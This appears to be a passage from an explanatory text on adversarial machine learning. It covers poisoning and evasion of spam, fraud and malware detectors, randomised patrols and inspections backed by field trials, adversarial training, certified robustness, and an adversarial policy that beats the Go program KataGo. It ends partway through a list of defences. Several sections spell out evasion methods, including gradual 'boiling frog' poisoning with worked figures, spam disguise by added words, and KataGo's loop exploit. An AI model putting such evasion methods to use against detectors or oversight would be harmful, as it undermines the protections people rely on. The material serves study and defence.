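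These experiments date from the 2000s and used filters trained on fairly small collections of mail. An attacker needs only about 100 messages to control 1% of a 10,000-message training set, but would need millions to control the same share of a large email provider's data. The results are therefore better evidence of how poisoning works than of how much damage it would do to such a provider today.

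Poisoning can also be gradual. Li and Vorobeychik describe "boiling frog" attacks, in which each change is too small to notice but the detector's baseline for normal behaviour moves a long way over time. Suppose a computer normally uploads 100 megabytes a day, and a detector raises an alarm if a day's total is more than 50 megabytes above the average of the previous ten days. An intruder who wants to steal files brings the total up to 150 on the first day. The average rises to 105, so he can reach 155 on the second. After ten days of this, the average is about 180 and he can upload almost 230 megabytes without an alarm. Also comparing each day with an average from several months earlier would expose him, but it would raise false alarms about computers whose normal use has grown.

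### How often to retrain

An evasion keeps working until the team has labels for it, retrains the detector and deploys the new version. If evasions start at random times, the wait for the next retraining averages half the interval between retrainings. The table assumes that labels take ten days and that the first retraining that uses them stops the evasion.

| Schedule | Wait for labels | Average wait for retraining | Testing and deployment | Average life of an evasion |
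|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Monthly** | 10 days | 15 days | 2 days | 27 days |
| **Weekly** | 10 days | 3.5 days | 2 days | 15.5 days |
| **Daily** | 10 days | 0.5 days | 2 days | 12.5 days |
| **Daily, with a two-week trial** | 10 days | 0.5 days | 14 days | 24.5 days |

Moving from monthly to weekly retraining saves 11.5 days, but moving from weekly to daily saves only three. Tax and colleagues say that online businesses have enough computing power to retrain every day, so late labels are likely to be the main obstacle. Investigators can shorten the wait by writing a simple rule against a new kind of fraud as soon as they recognise it. They can keep the rule until the model learns to catch the fraud.

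Large payment companies often run a new model alongside the old one before using it to make decisions, as in the two-week trial in the last row. The trial gives them time to notice a jump in false alarms or the effects of poisoned data, but it also gives thieves nearly two more weeks to use a trick that works against the old model.

Frequent retraining can also make a detector worse at catching old attacks. If a team trains only on the last three months, a fraud that the detector has blocked for a year may disappear from the data, because blocked payments have no labels and most thieves have given up trying. The next version may then fail to recognise it. Tax and colleagues report that fraudsters occasionally retry old attacks to see whether the system still catches them, but don't say how often these attempts succeed. A team can guard against such attempts by keeping examples of old attacks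 in the training data and testing every new version on them.

The best schedule also depends on who supplies the labels. An opponent has few ways to influence what a bank's own investigators conclude, so the bank can retrain on their findings every day. Anyone with an email account can report a message as spam, so a provider has good reason to check a sample of the reports before training its filter on them, even if some spam gets through in the meantime.

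## Planning for the opponent's reply and randomising checks

Retraining counters a trick after an opponent has used it. A designer can also estimate what the opponent gains from success and gives up by using each disguise, and use this to predict what the opponent will probably do. With that prediction, the designer can build a detector designed for the likely disguise, or make some checks random so that no disguise is completely safe.

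### A filter that expects disguise

Dalvi and colleagues assigned payoffs to both the spammer and the filter's owner. In their experiments, the owner gained 1 point for every message the filter classified correctly and lost 1 for every spam message it delivered. The owner lost 10, 100 or 1,000 points for each legitimate message the filter blocked, depending on the version of the experiment. The spammer gained 20 points for each spam message that got through and nothing for one that didn't.

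The spammer also lost points for every change he made. In the simplest version he lost 1 point for each added word, so he would add at most 20. In another version he lost 0.1 points for each added character. In a third he could only replace words with synonyms, losing 1 point for each. The penalties represent the effort of making the change and the damage it does to the advertisement.

The filter used naive Bayes, which weights each word by how much more often it appears in spam than in legitimate mail. The spammer's best reply is to bring the message's score below the threshold with the changes that lose him the fewest points. If those changes would lose him more than the 20 points he would gain, he sends the message as it is.

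Suppose a message scores 5 above the threshold and the spammer loses 0.1 points for each character he adds. Adding "linguistics" would lower the score by 5.5, and he would lose 1.1 points. Adding "verb" and "noun" would lower the score by 6, and he would lose only 0.8 points, so he adds those two.

The filter can now prepare its answer. Call the message that arrives x′, and let A(x) be the message the spammer sends when he starts from the advertisement x. The filter looks for every advertisement that he would have turned into x′ and adds up their probabilities:

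P(x′ arrives | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), over all x for which A(x) = x′

A message containing "verb" and "noun" is therefore suspicious if it would obviously be an advertisement without them and the spammer had no easier way to disguise it. The words are much weaker evidence of spam in a message that would have passed the filter without them.

The table gives the results for the 481 spam messages when the penalty for blocking a legitimate message was 10 points. When the spam was not disguised, the ordinary filter missed 94 messages.

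| Disguise | Missed by the ordinary filter | Missed by the prepared filter |
|---|---|---|
| **Added words, paid by the word** | 481 | 93 |
| **Added words, paid by the character** | 477 | 94 |
| **Synonyms** | 408 | 164 |

The prepared filter almost completely cancelled the effect of added words but was less effective against synonyms. It blocked one legitimate message in the synonym test and none in the others, compared with two for the ordinary filter.

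False alarms dropped because the formula assumes that a spammer always disguises a message when he would benefit from doing so. If a message looks like obvious spam but has no disguise, the filter therefore classifies it as legitimate. A lazy spammer who sent his old advertisement unchanged could get past the filter. The experiment included no such spammers, but a designer would have to allow for some.

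### When the opponent's costs are guesses

Dalvi and colleagues assumed that the spammer knows the filter completely, that each side knows the other's payoffs and costs, and that the spammer believes the filter makes no allowance for his attack. They admitted that real players would have only rough guesses. In the test, the spammer followed exactly the plan the filter had predicted, so 93 misses is close to the best this method could achieve.

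Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial classification: An adversarial risk analysis approach*, replaced the known values with probability distributions. Adversarial risk analysis is used to advise only one side. It treats the opponent's decision as uncertain and forecasts it by simulation. For example, the filter's owner may believe that adding a word lowers the spammer's payoff by 0.4 to 0.6 points. A program draws a value from that range, draws the spammer's other payoffs and beliefs in the same way, finds his best reply, and repeats the process many times. If 300 of 1,000 simulated spammers would turn advertisement x into message x′, the filter gives that disguise a probability of 30%, whereas the earlier method would have given it either 0 or 100%.

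The spammer's belief about his chance of being caught is the hardest quantity to estimate. It depends on how he thinks the filter works, which depends on what he thinks its owner expects of him, and so on without end. The researchers stop when the owner has no more information to add.

They tested the method on 4,601 emails, 1,813 of them spam, with a spammer who could add one word to each message. It classified more than 90% of messages correctly, well above an ordinary filter's accuracy under the same attack. They then gave the spammer beliefs that differed from those built into the filter. Accuracy stayed above 87%, and the method did better than a version that made no allowance for errors in those assumptions. But when the spammer behaved as predicted, a filter that allowed for a lot of uncertainty did worse than one that allowed for little.

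All these spammers came from the same general model, so the test covers errors in the model's numbers better than it covers an unforeseen kind of attack. The calculation also grows quickly with the number of words the filter looks for. This filter looked for 54, so a spammer who could add or remove any of them would have 2⁵⁴ possible versions of each message, about 18 quadrillion.

### One patrol and two sites

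Dalvi and colleagues also let their game continue, with each side replying to the other's last move. The spammer added the words that the filter treated as the strongest signs of legitimate mail, and the filter stopped counting them. He then dropped those words, so the filter began counting them again, and he went back to using them. The filter's results alternated between two levels for as long as the simulation ran.

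Suppose one patrol must choose between guarding an airport terminal worth 10 to an attacker and a car park worth 5. The attacker gains nothing at a guarded site, and the airport loses whatever he gains. If the patrol guards the terminal, he attacks the car park and the airport loses 5. If the patrol then moves to the car park, he attacks the terminal and the airport loses 10. If the patrol keeps moving to the site of the last attack, the airport loses 7.5 per attack on average, compared with 5 if the patrol stays at the terminal.

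Now suppose the patrol picks its site at random each day and guards the terminal with probability p. The terminal is unguarded with probability 1 − p, so attacking it is worth 10(1 − p) on average. The car park is unguarded with probability p and is worth 5p. The two are equal when

10(1 − p) = 5p, which gives p = 2/3

Both sites are then worth 10/3, or about 3.3. No other probability does better, because guarding the terminal more often makes the car park more attractive, and guarding it less often makes the terminal more attractive. Choosing by coin toss, for example, would leave the terminal worth 5.

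This is a Stackelberg game in which the airport commits to a mixed strategy. An attacker who watches for months may learn that the patrol is at the terminal two days in three, but he still won't know where it will be today. The airport therefore only has to keep each day's draw secret.

Many researchers look for a Nash equilibrium instead, a pair of strategies from which neither side can gain by changing only its own. In this example, the attacker attacks the terminal one time in three, and the patrol still covers it two days in three. When one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, the defender's best probabilities are the same whether or not the attacker sees them first, but in other games they can differ.

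### Random thresholds

A detector resembles the patrol if we treat each kind of payment as a site and flagging it as guarding it. Unlike a patrol, which can't be everywhere, a bank could flag every payment, but that would raise too many false alarms.

Suppose that on one day 500 honest customers transfer €4,000 each, 300 transfer €5,000 and 200 transfer €10,000. A thief has access to one account and gets one attempt, because the owner hears about any transfer that the bank holds. If the bank holds everything above €4,000, he sends €4,000 and always gets it.

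The bank can instead choose a limit K on the amount the thief can expect to steal. It never holds a transfer of K or less, and it holds a larger transfer of a euros with probability 1 − K/a. The thief's chance of success with any larger amount is then K/a, so he can expect to steal a × K/a = K. With K at €2,000, the bank holds half of €4,000 transfers, 60% of €5,000 transfers and 80% of €10,000 transfers. To apply the rule, it draws a random number u between 0 and 1 for each transfer and holds the transfer if a is greater than K/u.

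| Most the thief can expect | Honest transfers held, fixed threshold | Honest transfers held, random threshold |
|---|---|---|
| **€2,000** | 1,000 | 590 |
| **€4,000** | 500 | 180 |
| **€5,000** | 200 | 100 |

For each limit on theft, the random threshold holds far fewer honest transfers than the fixed one. A fixed threshold holds more large transfers than necessary, because holding just enough of them that the thief expects to gain no more from a large transfer than from a small one deters him equally well.

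In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016) let the defender use any classifier and found the Nash equilibria. In most cases of interest, the defender has to randomise, and she loses nothing by choosing only among thresholds on the attacker's reward. An ordinary detector instead sets its threshold on how suspicious a case looks. The attacker's best strategy is to copy the pattern of normal behaviour, but only within the range that gives him the highest reward.

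In their model, an attacker who is detected keeps his reward but incurs a fixed penalty. This fits a malicious phone app that earns money before the app store removes it. They point out that the model doesn't suit spam, because nobody reads a blocked message.

Roussillon and Loiseau (2021), in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings Under Uncertainty*, removed that restriction. Their attacker can gain or lose any amount, depending on what he tries and whether he succeeds. The defender knows only the probability of facing each type of attacker, which makes this a Bayesian game. A bank, for example, might expect some thieves to be able to empty an account and others to manage only one purchase. The best defence is again a random threshold. Unlike adversarial risk analysis, the basic version assumes that both sides know the possible types and their probabilities. The researchers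 also give ways for the defender to learn what she needs from data.

A designer can also switch at random between two detectors. Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, first proved a discouraging result about using just one. If its owner can learn a good detector efficiently from data, an opponent who sees enough of its decisions can learn an accurate copy just as efficiently. Switching puts a limit on the copy. Suppose two detectors disagree on a share Δ of cases, and the owner uses one of them with probability p and the other the rest of the time. The opponent's best copy is then wrong in this share of cases:

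Δ × min(p, 1 − p)

If the detectors disagree on 10% of cases and the owner uses each equally often, the copy is wrong in 5% of cases. If they disagree on only 2%, it is wrong in 1%. In experiments with emails from the energy company Enron, the benefit faded as the researchers trained the two filters on more data, probably because the filters became more alike. Good detectors tend to agree, so this protection weakens as the detectors improve.

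Vorobeychik and Li found that the owner should use both detectors equally against targeted attacks, and normally only the more accurate one against indiscriminate attacks. They had also expected the best mixture to shift gradually towards the more accurate detector, but it usually didn't.

### Is a random check fair?

With a random threshold, a bank can hold one customer's €5,000 transfer for a used car and let another customer's identical transfer through, purely because of the random draw. Most people would probably accept a short delay on this basis. They would be less likely to accept a police search or an investigation into their benefits when someone in the same position faces neither.

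A reasonable reply is that both customers had the same chance of a check before the draw. A fixed threshold picks out the same customers every time, such as a small business that regularly pays a supplier €5,100. Random selection spreads the burden of checks, and in the bank's case it also reduces the total.

But random checks give equal chances only to people whose cases look alike to the detector. If one group makes more of the large transfers, its members will still be checked more often, so the bank has to compare false alarm rates between groups, as it would with a fixed threshold. It also has to record each draw, because otherwise an official could single someone out and call the choice random. A random draw can justify a check but never a penalty, such as automatically stopping someone's benefits.

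### Airports and wildlife reserves

The field evidence on randomisation is better for patrols and inspections than for detectors. The four cases below differ considerably in what researchers compared and measured.

| Case | Comparison | Outcome measured |
|---|---|---|
| **ARMOR, Los Angeles airport** | No randomised control group | Weapons and other finds (detections) |
| **PAWS, wildlife reserves** | Areas with high and low predicted risk | Snares and other signs of poaching (detections) |
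| **Drink-driving checks, India** | Rotating checkpoints, fixed ones and none | Accidents and deaths (harm), and drunk drivers caught (detections) |
| **Fish-market inspections, Chile** | Predictable and unpredictable visits, frequent and rare ones | Illegal sales to undercover shoppers (offending) |

Police at Los Angeles International Airport began using ARMOR, a scheduling program designed by Milind Tambe's research group at the University of Southern California, in 2007. The program was based on a Stackelberg game much like the one with the terminal and the car park, but with more sites and several types of attacker. It produced random schedules for vehicle checkpoints on the roads into the airport and for dog patrols in the terminals, with more valuable targets more likely to be visited. Its developers have pointed to weapons that officers found at the checkpoints. Finding a gun in a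 car is useful, but it doesn't establish that the driver was planning an attack or that a handmade schedule would have missed him. Attacks on any one airport are so rare that even several years without one would be little evidence that the software worked.

Tambe's group later developed PAWS, which predicts where poachers will set snares and plans ranger patrols that are hard to anticipate. In field trials in Uganda and Cambodia, rangers found more signs of poaching in areas the software had rated high risk than in areas it had rated low risk. The trials therefore mainly tested the predictions, not random patrols. They also measured what rangers found rather than how many animals died. The number of snares found can rise because patrols have improved or because poaching has increased, and it would fall if poachers learned to hide their snares better.

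### Drink-driving checkpoints in Rajasthan

The strongest evidence about harm comes from a randomised trial with police in Rajasthan, India. *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2024) reports the trial, in which 223 police stations took part in two rounds, in 2010 and 2011. Each police chief named the three best places in his area to catch drunk drivers. Some stations then held every checkpoint at the best of the three, on the same day of the week as far as possible. Others moved their checkpoints between all three on random days. A control group carried on as before, with almost no checks.

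At stations with rotating checkpoints, accidents at night fell by 35% and deaths by 36%, relative to the control group. Fixed checkpoints had no significant effect on either. The result for deaths is less certain, and the difference in deaths between rotating and fixed checkpoints was not statistically significant. The difference in accidents was. (The paper's own summary credits rotating checkpoints with reductions of 17% and 25%, as does an earlier version by Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2019). According to the detailed results, those are the averages for all stations that held checkpoints.)

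The number of arrests was a misleading measure of drunk driving. At fixed checkpoints, police caught fewer drunk drivers per night as the weeks passed, but accidents across the area did not fall significantly, most likely because drivers had found another road. At rotating checkpoints, the number of drivers caught held steady while accidents fell.

The trial has some weaknesses. The accident records don't show whether a driver was drunk, and the police skipped many of the scheduled checkpoints. Banerjee (2017) entered the trial in a public registry about six years after it ended, so the entry can't confirm which results the researchers had planned to look at. Rajasthan also had almost no enforcement before the trial, so a place that already checks drivers regularly would probably gain less.

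Equal rotation isn't always the best mixture either. Banerjee and colleagues used the results to estimate how drivers learn, then simulated other campaigns. Drivers in Rajasthan began with little idea that quieter roads might have checkpoints, so the best plan was a 100-day campaign that convinced them the police were checking everywhere. If drivers had already known how the police worked, the best plan would have been a 20-day campaign with 90% of checkpoints on the most popular road.

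### Fish inspections in Chile

Chile bans the sale of hake, an overfished species, each September while the fish reproduce. For *Slippery Fish* (2022), Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak worked with the national fisheries service to vary its inspections of street markets in 2015. The trial covered 106 circuits, which are groups of vendors who move together between markets on different days. Inspectors visited 39 circuits on a predictable schedule and 44 on an unpredictable one. Of these 83 circuits, 34 received several visits a week and 49 received one. The other 23 circuits had no inspections. A vendor caught with hake lost the fish and was fined $200, about two weeks' earnings.

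The researchers measured the effect by sending people posing as ordinary customers to ask for hake, instead of relying on the inspectors' records. This catches sales that vendors have learned to hide from inspectors. It doesn't measure the actual harm, which is the loss of fish from the sea. It could also miss some sales, since a cautious vendor may have refused a stranger and sold to a regular customer.

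Predictable inspections became less effective over time, as vendors moved their sales to days and markets where they did not expect a visit. Unpredictable inspections worked better. Surprisingly, frequent inspections worked less well than rare ones.

Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak explain this with a model in which every visit teaches the vendor two things. He learns that inspections are common, which discourages him, and he learns how inspectors search, which helps him hide the fish. Let v be his gain from selling hake, F the fine, θ the chance of a visit that he expects, g the chance that hiding the fish saves him from the fine, and c the cost of hiding it. His expected gains are:

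- selling openly: v − θF
- selling from a hiding place: v − θF(1 − g) − c

The paper's simulations use a fine of 18, a hiding cost of 0.1 and an average gain of 1, and an experienced vendor avoids up to 70% of fines. A vendor who sells openly stops when the chance of a visit exceeds 1/18, or about 6%. One who has learned to hide his fish stops only when it exceeds 0.9/5.4, or about 17%. Once a vendor has learned from inspections to hide his fish, inspectors need to visit three times as often to stop him.

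The trial lasted only as long as the one-month ban. According to the model, frequent visits do better again in the long run, once vendors have no more tricks to learn. In the meantime, inspectors could vary how they search as well as when they come, so that vendors can't count on them never opening the cool box at the back.

The government also tried a simpler alternative to inspections, using letters and posters to ask people not to buy hake in September. Vendors can't get around a loss of customers as easily as they can learn to avoid inspectors. In an earlier version of the study, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2019) estimated that the campaign achieved two-thirds of the gains of the best inspection scheme and was almost as cost-effective. The government chose to expand the campaign.

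### When the payoffs are wrong

These schedules all depend on estimates of what the opponent wants. A bank can base its estimates on thousands of past frauds, while an airport may have only the opinions of its security staff.

Small errors in estimating a target's value to the attacker usually do little harm. Suppose the terminal is really worth 8 to him instead of the assumed 10. The patrol still guards it two days in three, so he attacks the car park and gains 3.3 on average. With the correct figure, the patrol would have limited his average gain to 3.1.

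Getting the order of the attacker's values wrong matters much more. If he actually values the car park at 10 and the terminal at 5, the same schedule gives him 6.7. Guarding each site half the time would limit the loss to 5 against either kind of attacker. An airport that has no idea which kind it faces may prefer that, even though the original schedule would limit the loss to 3.3 if its estimate were right.

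### When opponents don't calculate

Few criminals work out probabilities. In the patrol example this doesn't endanger the airport, because each site is worth the same 3.3 to the attacker. But if attackers always choose the car park out of habit, the airport could stop them all by guarding it every day instead of randomising, at least until they noticed.

The danger is greater when the attacker's gain differs from the damage he does. Suppose the car park is still worth only 5 to him, but a fuel tank stands next to it and an attack there would do 50 of damage to the airport. If the patrol guards the terminal slightly less than two days in three, an attacker who calculates correctly chooses the terminal, and the expected damage is about 3.3. But the two sites are almost equally attractive to him, so a slight misjudgement could send him to the car park, where the expected damage is about 33.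 Guarding the terminal only one day in six would limit the expected damage to 8.3 at either site, even if the attacker miscalculates.

PAWS modelled poachers as people who are more likely to choose a better place to poach but sometimes choose a worse one. Such a model needs data on how poachers behave, and it can go out of date when they change their habits.

Real opponents also have to discover the schedule. If they learn slowly, police can do better at first by concentrating on the worst spot, because most offenders will keep going there. Banerjee and colleagues suggest this may be why intensive patrols have sometimes cut crime without moving it elsewhere. Drivers in Rajasthan learned quickly, which favoured rotation.

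### Moving the problem elsewhere

A schedule protects only the places its designers included. Suppose they left out a cargo shed at the airport that is worth 4 to the attacker. The terminal and the car park are worth 3.3 each to him under the original schedule, so he attacks the shed and gains 4. If the patrol instead guards the terminal 64% of the time, the car park 27% and the shed 9%, or about one day in eleven, all three are worth about 3.6 to him.

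In Chile, some illegal sales moved from markets where vendors expected a visit to markets where they didn't. Unpredictable visits made moving them less useful.

The researchers in the Indian trial tested for displacement in several ways. The accident figures covered the whole area around each police station, not just the roads with checkpoints, so they included drunk drivers' crashes on side roads. The researchers found no sign that accidents had moved to the areas around neighbouring stations. Daytime accidents rose somewhat where checkpoints rotated, perhaps because people travelled earlier, but the increase was not statistically significant.

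The researchers also arranged one last check at every station, always at the second-best location. Stations that had used only the best location had never held a checkpoint at the second-best one, so displaced drivers should have turned up there in large numbers. Police instead caught 32% fewer drunk drivers than at control stations. Drivers who had met a checkpoint on the main road may have assumed that the alternative was risky too. This result is weaker evidence than the accident figures, because the effect wore off within about 39 days and only 109 stations carried out the last check. It is also hard to reconcile with the idea that drivers simply switched roads to avoid fixed checkpoints, though some may have moved to smaller roads where nobody was counting.

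## Training models to resist disguised inputs

Random checks make a disguise less reliable without changing how the detector scores it. A designer can also train the detector so that fewer disguises work, usually through adversarial training. Researchers developed this method mainly on pictures because a computer can alter a picture and check the result in a fraction of a second.

### Training against the worst change

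Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that give the lowest average loss L, a number that is high when the model is wrong or unsure. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, let an opponent alter each example first:

minimise over θ: E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is the input, y is its correct label, δ is the opponent's change, S is the set of permitted changes, and E is the average over all examples. The designer wants the weights that do best on average when the opponent makes the most damaging permitted change to every example. This is a Stackelberg game in which the designer moves first.

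Suppose S lets the opponent move each colour value in a picture by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, which researchers write as 8/255. One training step then goes as follows:

1. The program takes a batch of labelled pictures and moves every colour value by a random amount of up to 8.
2. It uses gradients to work out whether raising or lowering each value would increase the loss, and moves the value by 2 in that direction.
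3. If a value is now more than 8 away from the original, the program brings it back to 8. It then repeats steps 2 and 3 several times.
4. It adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered pictures, keeping the correct labels.

With seven repetitions, each training step takes roughly eight times as much computation as an ordinary one.

The search in steps 2 and 3, known as projected gradient descent, may not find the worst change. Mądry and colleagues tested this by running the search from 100,000 random starting points around the same picture. The searches ended at different altered pictures with very similar losses, which suggests that an opponent who relies on gradients will rarely find a much worse change. They also found that a network needs to be considerably larger to resist attacks than to classify ordinary pictures.

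### Where the protection ends

The set of input changes permitted during training is the designer's guess about what the opponent will do. Training does not optimize the model to resist changes outside this set, which the opponent has no reason to avoid.

Most tests use CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes, such as cats and lorries. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that one small network design classified 47% of pictures correctly when the attack could change each pixel value by up to 8. Accuracy was 33% at 12, 22% at 16 and 11% at 32, close to the 10% expected from guessing.

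The kind of change matters as well as its size. A model that resists small changes to every pixel may still fail if the opponent changes a few pixels a lot, as a sticker does. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten CIFAR-10 models using three measures of the size of a change, and reports finding failures that did not show up with a single measure.

A designer can widen the set of input changes that a model is trained to resist, but only up to a point. If the set includes changes that turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, no model can classify both pictures correctly.

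### Certified robustness

A model that resists every known attack may still fail against a better one. Certified robustness replaces the search for attacks with a proof that no change within a stated set can alter the model's decision on a particular input. Some methods calculate the full range of scores that the permitted changes could produce. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, developed a method that also works for large networks.

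Their system makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and takes the most common answer. Suppose a detector flags a share p of the noisy copies, and p is more than half. The system's decision then stays the same for any change smaller than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. If σ is 0.25 and the detector flags 97.7% of the copies, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2 and R is 0.5. The guarantee holds because a small change to the input shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so it can't reverse many of the votes.

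The size of a change here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values, on a scale from 0 to 1. Within a limit of 0.5, an opponent could change one value by half its range, or 100 values by about 13 out of 255 each. The guarantee doesn't cover a larger change, or a rotation that moves every pixel. It also covers only whether the decision is stable, not whether it is right, so a detector's decision can be certified even when it confidently classifies a fraud as legitimate.

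The noise lowers accuracy considerably. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues could certify a correct answer for 49% of pictures at R = 0.5. Accuracy on unaltered pictures was 67%, compared with about 76% for an ordinary network of the same design. At R = 3, the certified share was 12% and accuracy on unaltered pictures was 44%. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) raised the certified share at R = 0.5 to 71% by using an image-generating model to remove the noise before a larger network classified the picture.

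### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models from a public leaderboard with ordinary ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 model classified 75.3% of pictures correctly when a standard set of four attacks could change each pixel value by up to 8 out of 255. In 2017, the best model by Mądry and colleagues classified 46% correctly against the group's own attack. On unaltered pictures, the leading robust model was 93.6% accurate and the best ordinary model was 99.5% accurate, so the robust model made about 13 times as many mistakes.

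Some of that gap comes from comparing different kinds of network. When Bunzel could compare a model with an ordinary network of exactly the same design, adversarial training lowered accuracy by an average of 8 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet, where the permitted changes were half as large. One of the 30 ImageNet models was slightly more accurate than its ordinary counterpart.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) gives a mathematical argument that the trade-off between robustness and accuracy is sometimes unavoidable. In its example, a model can use two kinds of evidence. One strong sign is right 95% of the time, and the opponent can't change it. Many weak signs are almost always right when taken together, but the opponent can reverse them all with small changes.

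Without an opponent, the strong sign and the weak signs disagree in 5% of cases, and the weak signs are then right. A model that is 99% accurate must follow the weak signs in at least four-fifths of these cases. But an opponent can create the same kind of disagreement in the 95% of cases where the strong sign is right, and the model will get at least four-fifths of those wrong. Its accuracy under attack is therefore at most 19%. A model that uses only the strong sign is 95% accurate with or without an opponent. No amount of data would let a model avoid this choice between higher accuracy without an opponent and higher accuracy under attack.

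In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the distances between pictures of different classes in several common collections of real pictures. These distances were much larger than the changes an attacker was allowed to make, so a model that is both accurate and robust should be possible in principle, though it is hard to find with limited data.

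Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Perception Studies*, studied how much larger models and more data improve robustness. They reached about 74% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, but projected that accuracy would level off near 90% with further scaling. In a small test, they estimated that human accuracy would also level off at about 90%, because some of the altered pictures no longer clearly matched their labels.

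For pictures, much of the lost accuracy seems to come from too little data and computing power, though there is also a limit that even people share. The example by Tsipras and colleagues is closer to fraud detection, where some of the evidence that best catches careless thieves is easy to fake.

### From pictures to fraud and malware

Fraud and malware have no neat equivalent to changing an image's pixel values by 8/255. According to the National Academies' *Detection and Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks and Anomalies*, Josyula Rao of IBM pointed out at a 2019 workshop that the usual measures of distance match human perception poorly even for pictures, and that malware raises similar issues. A malware author can add a megabyte of unused code without affecting what the program does, while changing a single instruction may break it. A small distance is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient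 for a useful disguise.

Training is also harder, because the altered list of features may not match any working program. The designer can train on such lists anyway, but the model may then learn to resist attacks that nobody could carry out and miss feasible ones. The designer can instead disguise real programs during training, which took Pierazzi and colleagues a few minutes per app. At three minutes each, disguising the roughly 17,000 malicious apps in their collection would take one computer 35 days, and training normally goes through the data many times.

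A loss of accuracy that seems acceptable on CIFAR-10 could make a detector of rare cases useless. If adversarial training raised the false alarm rate of a bank's fraud detector by one percentage point, the bank would hold 10,000 more of every million honest payments.

Adversarial training can still help if the designer knows which disguises to expect. A bank that trains its model on split transfers should get better at catching them, but the 75% achieved on small images is of almost no use for predicting how much better.

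### Features that are costly to fake

A designer can instead rely on features that an opponent can't change without giving up part of what he wants. Ransomware has to overwrite its victim's files, no matter how its author disguises the code. A thief can choose the amount of a payment, but he can't give an account he opened yesterday a five-year history. He could buy an old account, but that is expensive.

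Monotonic models apply this idea to added content. A model is monotonic if increasing a feature can never lower the suspicion score. The linear detector described at the beginning is monotonic if none of its weights are negative. If each feature is 1 when a program contains a certain item and 0 when it doesn't, adding an item can only change a 0 to a 1, so it can't lower the score.

A monotonic spam filter would ignore the common English words that spammers used as padding. The video-game text that got malware past Cylance would not have helped against a monotonic antivirus model. In effect, the design certifies the model against additions of any size, but it does not protect against an opponent who removes or replaces the suspicious parts.

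A monotonic malware detector can't count any feature of a program as evidence that the program is harmless. In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) trained such a detector on more than a million programs. It caught 62% of malware at a false alarm rate of 1%, a drop of about 13% from an unrestricted detector. An antivirus company can run a monotonic model next to an ordinary one and flag a file if either does, but it then has to handle false alarms from both.

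Designers often drop features that add little accuracy on past data, because a model with too many can learn accidental patterns. Li and Vorobeychik showed in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification* that dropping features can help an opponent who replaces one feature with another. If "money" and "cash" usually appear in the same spam, a designer may keep only "money" as a warning sign. The spammer can then write "cash" instead, which conveys the same message without triggering that warning sign.

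In one study, researchers trained four kinds of filter on Enron emails, using between 5 and 1,000 words as features, and simulated spammers who could send a few test messages. In one version, a spammer could swap a word for one that differed by up to two letters, such as "claerance" for "clearance". The filters generally needed more features to do their best against these spammers than against unaltered spam. In earlier models, including Lowd and Meek's, a disguised message lost more value to the spammer the more it differed from the original. This overstates the loss when a substitute word does the same job, so it understates how often a spammer will use one.

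A simple remedy is to treat interchangeable words as one feature, so that "money", "cash" and "m0ney" all count the same. This often did better than two earlier methods designed for adversarial tasks on the Enron emails, but it did relatively poorly on mail from a linguistics list. Li and Vorobeychik also built a Stackelberg model that selected the features, and it kept more of them when the spammer had more attempts.

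Their result does not contradict the case for monotonic models, which also discard information, because the effect depends on which information the designer discards. A spammer loses a disguise when the filter stops treating "linguistics" as a sign of honest mail, but gains one when it stops treating "cash" as a sign of spam.

### A superhuman Go player with a blind spot

The clearest test of an AI system in a direct contest comes from Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program, learned mainly by playing against itself. Before each move it searches possible continuations, and researchers measure the amount of search in "visits". With 64 visits per move, KataGo plays better than any human.

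In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent specifically to beat KataGo. The opponent played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It began with early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

The first opponent led KataGo, which was playing without search, to pass too early and lose under the scoring rules in use. The researchers blocked this trick and trained a new opponent, which got KataGo to build a large loop of stones and then surrounded and captured it, apparently because KataGo misjudged whether the stones were safe. The new opponent won more than 97% of games when KataGo searched enough to play at a superhuman level, and 72% when KataGo used 10 million visits per move. Training this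 opponent took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

The program trained to beat KataGo loses to amateur Go players. Human experts learned to play its loop attack without a computer's help and consistently beat several superhuman programs with it. KataGo's strength against ordinary opponents therefore did not predict how it would perform against an opponent that had learned its weaknesses.

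Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- **Extra positions.** KataGo's developers started a small share of its practice games, at most a few tenths of a percent, from positions that included the loop attack.
- **Repeated rounds.** The researchers trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo, and continued for nine rounds.
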